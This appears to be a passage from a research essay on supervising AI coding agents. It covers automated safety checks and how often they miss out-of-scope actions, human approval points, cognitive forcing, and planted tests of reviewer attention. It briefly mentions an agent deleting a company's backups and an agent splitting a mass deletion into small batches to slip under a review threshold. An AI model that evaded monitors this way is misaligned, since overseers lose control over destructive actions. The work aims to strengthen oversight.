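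The checks approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of the authorised actions, which was not significantly different from how often they blocked out-of-scope ones. On these tasks, the checks' d′ may have been close to zero.

That result differs from Anthropic's August result, in which the check blocked 89% of dangerous commands and the testers only 13.6%, because the commands were different. Anthropic used clearly dangerous ones. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of earlier commands, so the check had no access to it.

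Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change, and reran the checks on the same actions.

| Check | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With the scope stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

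One sentence reduced both kinds of error, which a stricter criterion alone could not do. A stronger model didn't reliably help. It cut Claude Code's misses from ten out of 24 to one, but only because it refused to answer the harder questions and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the stronger model raised wrongful blocks from 23 to 134.

The extra sentence also helped the agents, which proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs when they repeated the tasks with the scope stated. However, Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the benchmark's answer key. Real users would have to think of the right restriction themselves, and may not realise that an agent could mistake a colleague's files for the user's. An agent could ask, but Claude Code's automatic mode encourages it to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, even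 when a short answer might be most useful.

This experiment also shows why a second model may be a poor safeguard against the first. If an agent proposes ten harmful actions and the check normally misses 10% of such actions, about one would get through, provided the check's errors are unrelated to the agent's. But if six of the ten came from a misunderstanding that the check shared, all six could get through, plus perhaps one of the others. In these tests, Qwen Code used the same model to propose actions and to check them. Using a different model might help with some errors, but it still couldn't apply a rule it hadn't been given.

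Hiding the agent's explanations from the check keeps the agent from persuading it, but doesn't solve this problem. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but mistakenly treated something the user had said as permission.

The makers of an automated check can fix it for everyone, which is a clear advantage over a tired reviewer. The AI safety company Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's check with invented cases, and Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve it. According to Anthropic, the miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But an undiscovered weakness in the check affects every user at once, whereas human reviewers tend to have different blind spots.

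People may also come to trust the check too much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a finding from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview that greater autonomy gives users natural incentives to supervise less. Parasuraman's participants missed faults when reliable automation handled most of them, and a check that is nearly always right could have the same effect on developers. Anthropic's August experiment can't show whether it does, because the testers and the check judged the commands separately, and nobody measured how closely the testers would watch if they knew a check was running.

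### What is left for human judgement

People may contribute most before the agent starts. The user knows whose files can be deleted, which database is live and what the request was meant to cover. Stating this once at the start can prevent errors that even a careful check or repeated approval prompts could miss. Someone also has to decide what the agent can access and which actions no request should authorise.

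Some decisions still need a person while the system is working. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A sensible division would also send people the cases where evidence is missing or the company's tolerance for risk is in dispute. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar division for its own staff, in which everyday actions meet little friction and riskier ones are reviewed, though an automated reviewer now handles some of those reviews.

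Reviewers who see only the hardest cases may lose their feel for what normal work looks like, a problem similar to those Bainbridge described. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest reserving some decisions for people even when automation could make them, to keep reviewers engaged and preserve their skills. These decisions take up some of the attention that filtering was meant to save, so an organisation has to choose ones that reviewers will learn from.

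## Required override points: stops that need a human decision

A required override point is a step where the workflow halts until an authorised person makes a deliberate decision. For example, a bank may hold every large transfer until a manager releases it.

A complete override point has six parts. An event triggers it, such as an attempt to delete customer records. The action stays on hold unless someone releases it. The reviewer sees information that doesn't come from the system's summary, because a system that misinterprets its task will probably describe it wrongly too. Someone with the authority to refuse makes the decision. If nobody answers, the system stays in a safe state. A log records what the reviewer saw and decided.

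A coding agent's approval prompt has a trigger and a halt but often lacks some of the other parts of a required override point. The agent writes the description, and the person answering is usually the one waiting for the work to finish. A halt forces someone to answer but doesn't ensure that they think about the answer. Anthropic's testers had to answer every prompt, yet most of them approved the dangerous command.

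### Warnings, hard limits and emergency stops

A person can dismiss an ordinary warning without anyone else's agreement, but some alerts in hospital software can only be overridden by someone else. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes a review by Yale researchers, who called an alert a "hard stop" if it prevented an action altogether or required a third party to override it. With a "soft stop", the user can carry on after entering a reason. A passive alert requires no response.

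Infusion pumps for newborns show how much it can matter whether staff can override a limit. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* covers three years of attempts to program doses above the pumps' limits. Staff overrode 8,075 of 10,168 alerts (79%) at the upper soft limit. All 160 attempts to exceed the upper hard limit were cancelled, including some for doses many times the maximum.

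The staff may not have thought harder at the hard limit, since they couldn't override it. A limit that nobody can override works even if everyone has stopped paying attention, but it also blocks legitimate exceptions. Researchers examined 20 of the 160 cases and found that 15 were real discrepancies, while the other five may have been attempts to fill the tubing quickly. A required override point is useful when some exceptions are legitimate and a person can recognise them.

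Unlike an override point, an emergency stop lets the system keep running until somebody intervenes. In *LATTICE*, a proposed architecture for autonomous AI operations, some actions wait for an operator's approval, while a separate channel for emergency stops is meant to respond within a tenth of a second. That speed helps only once the operator has noticed the problem and thought to press the button. An override point doesn't require anyone to notice that a decision is due, though the reviewer still has to notice what is wrong with the action.

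### Six variants

Designers can make a stop more demanding in several ways, and each addresses a different lapse.

| Variant | Lapse it addresses | How it can become routine |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking alert | Dismissing a warning by reflex | People learn the quickest way around it |
| Typed confirmation | Clicking before reading | People copy the required words without checking them |
| Required reason | Approving without considering why | People pick the same reason every time |
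| Delay | Answering faster than anyone could read | People do something else until the time is up |
| Judgement before seeing the AI's | Adopting the AI's answer without forming one | People enter a token guess, then accept the AI's answer |
| Approval by two people | A lapse by one reviewer | Each relies on the other |

Typed confirmation works best if the words are informative. Typing "yes" soon becomes as automatic as clicking, whereas typing the name of the database at least makes the reviewer look at the name, though they can still copy it from the screen without considering whether it is the right database. With a coding agent, the confirmation also has to happen somewhere the agent can't type, or the agent may supply the words itself.

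Reviewers who must give a reason for an override can easily give a stock answer. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a blood-pressure alert that clinicians could override by choosing a reason from a list that included "will review chart" and "other". Those answers are quick to give and hard to check. It is better to ask a question whose answer could later be shown to be wrong, such as which backup the reviewer would restore from. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at high-stakes moments. That question is harder to answer by habit, at least the first few times.

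### The prescribing-alert trial

The best test of a blocking alert is a randomised trial that Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients taking warfarin. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who ordered the two together, but some clinicians prescribed them anyway (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*).

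The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, mostly resident doctors, either to a new alert or to the existing phone calls. The alert blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A clinician could stop the other drug, phone the pharmacy, or record that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the pneumonia option only seven times, so most who wanted an exception had to involve a pharmacist.

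A response counted as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%). In the group that did not receive the alerts, it happened on 20 of the 148 occasions (13.5%) when one would have appeared.

The effect is large, though the ten-minute limit may exaggerate the alert's advantage. The alert appeared immediately, while a pharmacist might call after the ten minutes had passed, and an order changed then wouldn't have counted as a success. Every avoided order also counted as a success, even if the patient needed both drugs.

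The alerts involved only 52 patients, and four of them had problems with their treatment. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic that should have been prescribed to prevent infection. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days.

The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because it considered these delays too serious. The board had originally been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from half the clinicians was ethical. According to Penn Medicine, the delays harmed none of the four patients. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Finding out would require checking how many patients suffered from taking the two drugs together.

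The trial shows that a stop can be hard to make safe without follow-up. Blocking a bank transfer usually leaves the money where it was, but a patient with an infection may get worse while an antibiotic order is on hold. The alert relied on the clinician to make the phone call. A safer design might have sent each blocked order to a pharmacist, who would have to contact the clinician within a set time.

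Desired responses to the alert were most common in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end. Clinicians may have grown used to the alert or learned how to get an order through. They had repeated chances to do either, since 55 clinicians triggered all 194 alerts, an average of 3.5 each.

### Later reviews and workarounds

The Yale review covered 32 articles on hard stops. Four studies compared them directly with soft stops, and in three the hard stops worked better. In the fourth, both kinds improved the rate at which doctors renewed orders for physical restraints, with no difference between them. None of the studies compared how often the two kinds of alert led to harm, the comparison most needed after the Philadelphia trial.

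Some staff found ways around the stops. According to TechTarget, one hospital made doctors record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could complete a note. Documentation didn't improve, and doctors reported avoiding the template altogether. In another study, the researchers suspected users were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the stop. In a third, many doctors took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when it produced contradictory records.

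These workarounds can leave an organisation worse off than a warning that people openly ignore, because a false entry makes the record wrong and hides the disagreement that an override would have shown. Hospitals where staff accepted hard stops more readily had generally involved them in designing the stops and responded quickly to complaints. One study attributed acceptance partly to how rarely the stops appeared.

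*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), a broader review, found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. Most of the alerts interrupted the clinician and required a response, but few were as hard to override as the one in Philadelphia. Alerts improved prescribing in eight of 13 randomised trials (62%), compared with 50 of the 56 other studies (89%), which mostly compared results before and after an alert's introduction. Those before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence because prescribing may have been improving anyway in some of the hospitals.

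None of the four studies of passive alerts was a randomised trial, but all reported improvement too, so an alert may not have to interrupt people to work. The case for a blocking stop is stronger when a mistake would be severe and the existing warning has already failed, as it had with warfarin.

### Making people think before they accept advice

A blocking stop makes people respond, but they may still accept whatever the system suggests. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that push people to reason about a decision before making it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran a well-known experiment on cognitive forcing with AI advice.

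The study's 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, where they answered first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

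| | Immediate advice | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but didn't make them more accurate overall. The figures imply people lost some of the benefit of good advice. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so an overall score of 56% with immediate advice means people got about 72% right when the AI was right. With forcing, they got about 67% right in those cases. This rough calculation is consistent with people becoming more reluctant to follow the AI in general, as well as better at spotting its mistakes.

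Greater reluctance to approve could still be worthwhile when an agent tries to delete a database, because wrongly approving the deletion can do far more harm than needlessly refusing it.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who liked and trusted the AI more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a stop works. People who enjoy mentally demanding work benefited more from forcing than others did. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so it's unclear from this experiment whether answering first works better than waiting.

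Recent studies are less encouraging. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates before seeing an AI's. In their final answers, they gave their first estimates only slightly more weight than the AI's. They moved towards the AI whether its estimate was better or worse than their own, and moved further under time pressure. Moving partway towards advice is often sensible, because the average of two estimates tends to be closer to the truth than either, but the experts did so even when the AI's estimate was worse. Recording a judgement first gives reviewers something to compare with the AI's answer, but doesn't ensure that they will keep to their own judgement.

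*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on these judgements, and they were least effective among people who don't enjoy demanding thought.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on tasks closer to an agent's work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted errors in three of the tasks. Before judging the AI's work, some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, some answered both kinds, and some answered neither.

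People who examined the assumptions gave the most accurate feedback, but only the group asked about changed steps did significantly worse than they did. No group did significantly better than the people who answered no questions. The questions didn't significantly increase overall workload. People found the questions about changed steps more helpful, but the group that answered them accepted faulty work most often.

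A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In it, the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high for people who examined assumptions as for those who answered no questions. But people were also more accurate on the tasks with errors in this analysis, whereas they were less accurate on them in the raw results. Ghosh and colleagues may therefore have coded accurate answers as inaccurate in the adjusted analysis, in which case the questions about assumptions helped. Until someone resolves this, the experiment only weakly supports either conclusion.

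### Waiting is not the same as thinking

A delay is the simplest way to slow a reviewer down, but people can do whatever they like during it. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, compared a delay with a requirement to do some of the work. People wrote an essay about the four-day week with a chatbot that at first acted only as a tutor. For one group, the chatbot would write text once they had stated a position and given an argument for it. For another group, it would write text after the same amount of time that somebody in the first group had taken to reach that point.

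Sixty people in the delay group gained access before finishing. At that point, 38 of them had not yet stated a position and a supporting argument, and 16 had written nothing. A timer can therefore easily run out before a reviewer has started thinking.

Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages without help. The group that had to write first was about as good at finding flawed passages as the delay group, and finished faster. Compared with people who had an ordinary chatbot from the start, the write-first group reported more effort and spent longer writing, but their total time did not differ significantly. Su and colleagues recruited the delay group later instead of assigning people to it at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the results. The study also used essay writing, which is quite different from approving a command.

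An override point should ask the reviewer for a small piece of relevant work instead of imposing a 30-second wait, during which the reviewer can read email. For example, a reviewer who has to enter which customers a deletion will affect must find out, or at least guess.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Even a careful reviewer can't judge an action from a misleading description. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine. The reviewer could discover the problem only by learning how the agent made the file.

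The researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens. The first screen showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth showed the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows.

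Their results also give each screen's sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) if refused unsafe requests count as hits and refused safe requests count as false alarms.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Instructions and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds | 1.6 | 0.35 |
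| Combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds | 1.8 | 0.19 |

People with more information were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones and more willing to refuse. The greater willingness to refuse mattered more. If only their ability to tell requests apart had improved, with d′ rising from 1.3 to 1.8 and c staying at 0.75, they would have refused about 55% of the unsafe requests, up from 45%. With the combined-effect screen, they refused 76%.

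Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The last two screens differed by about eight percentage points in unsafe approvals, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a 20-point improvement to a four-point worsening. Both were much more demanding to use than the short description. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, which left little time to become careless, and half the requests were unsafe, so the results probably overstate how many rare problems a tired reviewer would catch.

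A display like this needs a separate program that records what the agent does and works out the consequences without relying on the agent's account. Hossain and colleagues tested such a program and found that it detected 89% of 120 violations, so a reviewer who depended on it would get no warning about roughly one in nine. The program is designed to report missing evidence as missing instead of treating the action as safe, so the reviewer at least knows where to look.

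### Two reviewers

A second reviewer may catch what the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of dangerous requests, either can block a request, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they will miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, and catch 84%. They will also refuse more harmless requests, almost 12% if each alone refuses 6%.

This advantage disappears if each reviewer relaxes because the other is there. If each catches only 37% when paired, together they catch about 60%, the same as one careful person working alone.

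Some evidence suggests that people relax when someone else is also checking. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes two aviation studies in which two-person crews detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. The researchers could only speculate that crew members had checked less. Other experiments, which simulated a chemical plant, recorded how often people checked the automation's decisions. People checked less when they worked in pairs, and in one experiment a pair together checked no more decisions than one person alone.

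Psychologists call this social loafing. The people in these studies worked at the same time, so the results may not fully apply when one person approves a request before passing it on. But the second person could still assume the first has already checked, and the first could expect the second to catch any mistake. Wolfe and colleagues also found that searching in pairs did not solve the problem of missed rare targets.

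Two attentive reviewers can make the same mistake if they see the same misleading screen. Suppose that 20% of dangerous requests look harmless on the screen, and each reviewer independently catches three-quarters of the rest. One reviewer catches 60% of dangerous requests, and two catch 75%, compared with 84% if their misses were unrelated. Adding more reviewers could never raise the total above 80%, so a better display would help more than another reviewer.

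Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second prevents copying, though the second will still know that somebody else is checking. Organisations can also give the two reviewers different questions. For a deletion, one could confirm which records should go and the other could test the backup. Each person is then clearly responsible for something, but neither backs up the other, so an error in the choice of records can still get through. Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing a reviewer who doesn't benefit from approval. That may matter more than the number of reviewers, because two developers with the same deadline both have a reason to approve.

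### An example: deleting production records

Suppose a company wants an agent to move its customer records to a new database layout, then delete 40,000 duplicates from the old one. The agent may write the migration, test it on a copy of the data and fill the new tables. It must stop before deleting anything from production.

The trigger for a stop should depend on permissions instead of the wording of a command. The agent's database account can read production records and add new ones, but only a separate release service can delete or overwrite them. A deletion hidden in a script with a harmless-sounding name therefore still has to go through that service. The service also adds up deletions across the whole job. Otherwise the agent could divide 40,000 deletions into 400 small batches, each below the threshold for review.

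When the agent requests the deletion, the release service runs its own read-only query to find which records the script would affect. The reviewer enters how many records they expect to lose before the service shows them the result. They should get this number from the company's list of duplicates. If they copy it from the agent's plan, the comparison can show that the script doesn't match the plan, but not that the plan is wrong.

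At the override point, the reviewer sees the name of the live database, the user's original instruction, the exact script, and the number of records it would delete. The reviewer also sees how many of those records belong to customers who were active in the past month, and the date of the last successful restore from backup. If the reviewer expected 40,000 records and the query found 412,000, including 90,000 from active customers, they can see that something is wrong without understanding the script.

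The owner of the customer database or a named deputy decides, not the developer waiting for the migration. They can approve the deletion, refuse it or ask for changes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some tools already let people edit an action as well as approve or reject it. Here, any edit creates a new request with a new count of affected records, because the approval covers only the script the reviewer saw. The approval also lapses if the count changes before the script runs.

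If the owner doesn't answer within four working hours, the request goes to the deputy. After a day it expires and nothing gets deleted. The agent can finish other work but can't submit the deletion again until a person asks it to.

Waiting is safe only if the company has planned the migration to allow for it. The customer website should already be running on the new tables, with the old ones left in place, so that a day's delay does little more than use extra storage. If the company had taken the website offline until the deletion finished, an unanswered request would keep customers locked out, and managers would soon press the reviewer to approve it without checking it.

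The company also needs a way to reverse a wrong approval. The release service first moves the records to a holding area for 30 days, during which the owner can restore them with one command. The company also keeps a separate backup in an account that the agent can't reach, unlike the backups that the agent at PocketOS deleted. Permanently deleting the records after 30 days requires another decision, and by then the company will have had time to find out whether anyone needed them.

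The service saves the screen as the reviewer saw it, the number they expected, their decision, their name and the time. It also saves the script that ran and the number of records it moved. If something goes wrong, an investigator can find out whether the reviewer overlooked a discrepancy or the screen never showed one.

This stop could become routine too. If the team runs 30 migrations a month and every count matches, the owner may start typing whatever number appears in the agent's message. The company could make the stop rarer by exempting temporary tables that nobody uses. It should also record how long harmless migrations wait, since the ethics board in Philadelphia learned of the treatment delays only because the researchers checked for them every month. Before relying on the stop, the company should test it on a copy of the database with nobody available to answer, and confirm that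 all the records are still there the next day.

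## Measuring and restoring reviewers' attention

A log of approvals shows that a reviewer answered each request, but not what the reviewer would have done with a dangerous one. A company that relies on human review needs to know what share of real problems its reviewers catch, and whether that share falls over a shift or a year. If it falls, the company needs a way to raise it again.

### Indirect signs of attention

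The easiest measures of attention to collect are all indirect. An approval rate depends on how many requests were harmful. Confidence ratings barely distinguished programmers who fixed a hidden defect from those who missed it, and eye movements identified slow responses to an autopilot only slightly better than chance.

Response times look more useful, since a person who answers faster than anyone could read has not read the request. Slower responses are hard to interpret. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) followed 22 airport security screeners who inspected X-ray images of cabin baggage for up to an hour at a time. As a session went on, the screeners spent less time on each image and sent fewer bags for a manual search. They still caught about the same share of test images when their workload was low or average, and caught fewer only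 when they were working through images quickly. A supervisor who saw only the shorter times and fewer searches could easily have concluded that they had stopped looking properly, even at the lower workloads.

A planted test is a problem the tester already knows about, placed among real cases. The share of planted tests a reviewer catches is a direct estimate of the reviewer's hit rate, at least for similar problems.

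### How many tests are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted problems. The obvious estimate of the hit rate is 90%, but a somewhat worse reviewer could have had a lucky run. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the range of plausible hit rates, is:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number of tests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 18 catches in 20 tests, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the reviewer may be missing as few as 3 problems in every 100 or as many as 30.

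| Tests | Caught | 95% interval for the hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% |

A perfect score also doesn't prove that a reviewer catches every problem. A reviewer who misses a share m of problems has a probability of (1 − m)ⁿ of catching all n tests. With 60 tests, that probability is 5% when m is about 4.9%, so a reviewer with no misses could plausibly have a miss rate near 5%. As a rule of thumb, when a reviewer misses no tests, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 3 divided by the number of tests. Showing that a reviewer misses fewer than one problem in 100 takes about 300 tests without a miss.

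Measuring attention drift takes more tests than measuring an average catch rate, because it requires a comparison. If a reviewer catches 90 of 100 tests early in their shifts and 80 of 100 late, the drop is ten percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 20 points. The tester should also choose the times at random. Otherwise the late tests might all fall on busy afternoons, and workload could explain the difference.

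### Threat image projection

Airports have run planted tests on a large scale for years. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. The airport version, threat image projection, inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over a four-year period. The airport's software added a false threat to the images of 2.9% of bags. It chose the item at random from libraries of about 1,000 images, which showed each item from four angles, and placed it at a random position.

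A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the false threat, in case the bag also contains a real one. If it wasn't, colleagues search the bag by hand or test it for explosives. The software records a hit when the screener flags a planted threat and a miss when the screener lets it through. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low need more training, and some airports also reward or penalise them for their scores.

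One score shouldn't count for much. Psychologists use "reliability" for the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between them instead of chance. If a set of tests has reliability r, a set k times as long should have a reliability of:

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Under the Spearman-Brown formula, doubling the number of tests raises a reliability of 0.7 only to about 0.82. Buser and colleagues found that the formula fitted data from an airport well, and used it to work out how many tests each screener needed.

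| Reliability | Tests needed, first half-year | Tests needed, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

They consider 0.7 enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. In the last half-year, no screener had taken the 728 tests needed for 0.9.

By then, more tests were needed to tell good screeners from weaker ones, because the average hit rate had risen and the differences between screeners were smaller. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images, since the airport was replacing only some of them each year, about a tenth or more. The data can't show which of these happened, so the rising scores don't prove that the airport had become safer.

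### Do the scores predict real detection?

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the items in nearly 1,200 tests. Their odds of catching an item were almost 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation higher they scored on planted images. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average would catch about 85% of the items instead of 79%.

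The scores are useful for finding screeners who need help, but they overstate how many real threats a screener would catch. Hit rates were higher on the planted images than in the covert tests, which Buser and colleagues take as a sign that the images are easier. Some of the gap could also come from how the airport's staff chose and hid the items for the covert tests.

The software's main limitation is that it doesn't measure a screener's false-alarm rate. It counts how many ordinary bags a screener rejects, but many of those contain something that breaks the rules, such as a large bottle of water.

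Even with both rates, d′ may mislead. It assumes that the evidence varies as much among dangerous cases as among harmless ones. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, found that this assumption didn't suit baggage screening, and that a related measure called dₐ worked better:

dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [Z(hit rate) − s × Z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread of the evidence among harmless bags divided by its spread among dangerous ones. They put this ratio at about 0.6. When s is 1, dₐ is the same as d′. Suppose a tired screener becomes more reluctant to reject bags, so that hits fall from 86% to 64% and false alarms from 20% to 2%. The screener's d′ rises from 1.9 to 2.4, which looks like an improvement, but dₐ stays at 1.9. Nobody has established the right value of s for people approving an agent's commands, so reporting both the hit and false-alarm rates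 is safer than reporting d′ alone.

### Artificial tests, extra work and more problems

Some planted threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images. They judged that 34% showed a visible flaw, such as a bomb passing through the heel of a shoe, or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software put the threat among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% in a bag.

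Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, gave the same images to 83 other screeners. Threats at an odd angle to their surroundings were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. They estimated that without the badly aligned threats, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. This correction to the scores is small, but it accounts only for poor alignment, not for scenes that no smuggler would choose.

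The tests also take time, because the screener has to inspect a bag again after finding a planted threat in it. At a rate of two or three bags in 100, the added time seems modest.

Planted tests also make problems more common, and people miss fewer targets when targets are less rare. Airports want this effect. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 gets 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and tries to make as few mistakes as possible. Under the formula for the best criterion, the reviewer catches about 10% of the harmful requests. Adding 20 planted ones raises that to about 23%, with two or three more false alarms. The test score therefore reflects how well the reviewer does when expecting tests, and may be too high for the same person after the tests stop.

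Screeners who have only ever seen planted bombs on the screen may also wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the software tells them it isn't a test. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping covert tests, where the suspicious object is real.

### Planted tests for people who review AI

Anthropic's swapped-prompt experiment was a planted test of people supervising an AI agent, and Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects in AI-written code. Each study tested a group at a single point in time. A company could test its own reviewers continuously, as airports do.

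Suppose a developer answers 200 approval prompts a day and the company replaces 2% of them with harmful-looking ones. The developer would then get four tests a day and reach 100 in 25 working days. A team of ten would reach 100 in two and a half days, which is enough for a rough estimate of the team's hit rate, but its manager would learn almost nothing about any one person.

Tests must be harmless even if a reviewer approves them. For commands, the company can change only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did. Planted defects in code are riskier, because a reviewer who misses one has approved faulty code. The test system should automatically block that code from release rather than rely on someone to remember to remove the defect.

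Realistic tests may be harder to design here than at an airport. A gun is prohibited in anyone's bag, but a command to delete a branch may be harmful only because the branch belongs to a colleague. If the company plants only obviously disastrous requests, its reviewers may score well and still miss cases that depend on context. It would do better to adapt tests from its own past incidents and add harmless requests that look alarming, to measure false alarms as well.

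Like the screeners, reviewers should know that the company uses planted tests, but not which requests are tests. After a reviewer answers a test, the system should reveal it and explain what was wrong. When a reviewer flags a real request, the system should never treat the request as safe just because it was not a test.

### Breaks and rotation

EU rules normally limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images (regulation quoted in CASRA's *Science Security*, 2018). During that time, screeners usually do another job at the checkpoint, such as searching bags by hand. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) suggests that the limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, not from studies of baggage screening.

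The most direct test of breaks is the 2020 experiment by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger. Screeners worked through simulated baggage images for 60 minutes. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked without stopping. Performance didn't decline in either group. The breaks made people less distressed, which is a good reason to have them, but they didn't improve detection.

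In the 2023 field study, Buser and colleagues randomly assigned screeners at an airport either to the usual rotation after about 20 minutes or to sessions of up to an hour. Over four months, the two groups caught almost the same share of planted threats on average (85.7% and 85.5%).

This is good evidence against a strict 20-minute limit, but it doesn't show that anyone can screen safely for an hour. Sessions in the longer group averaged only 35 minutes, and screeners could stop when they felt tired. In a survey afterwards, they said the work became difficult after about 39 minutes on average. Both groups received planted tests with immediate feedback throughout, and people who get neither may tire sooner.

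Workload seems to matter more than time on task. In an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues summarise, screeners who inspected more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of planted threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Those who inspected fewer images showed no decline. A company might therefore do more good by slowing the queue than by scheduling extra breaks. Differences between individual screeners explained over five times as much of the variation in hit rates as time, workload and the other measured conditions together.

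None of these experiments separates the effects of rotation from those of rest, because a screener who moves to another position both stops looking at images and starts a different task. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents. Rotation probably suits a queue of unrelated requests better than a long project, where a new reviewer may not know what the user originally asked for.

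### Immediate feedback

Mackworth found that telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove the vigilance decrement. Airport data can't confirm this, because threat image projection both provides feedback and makes threats more common.

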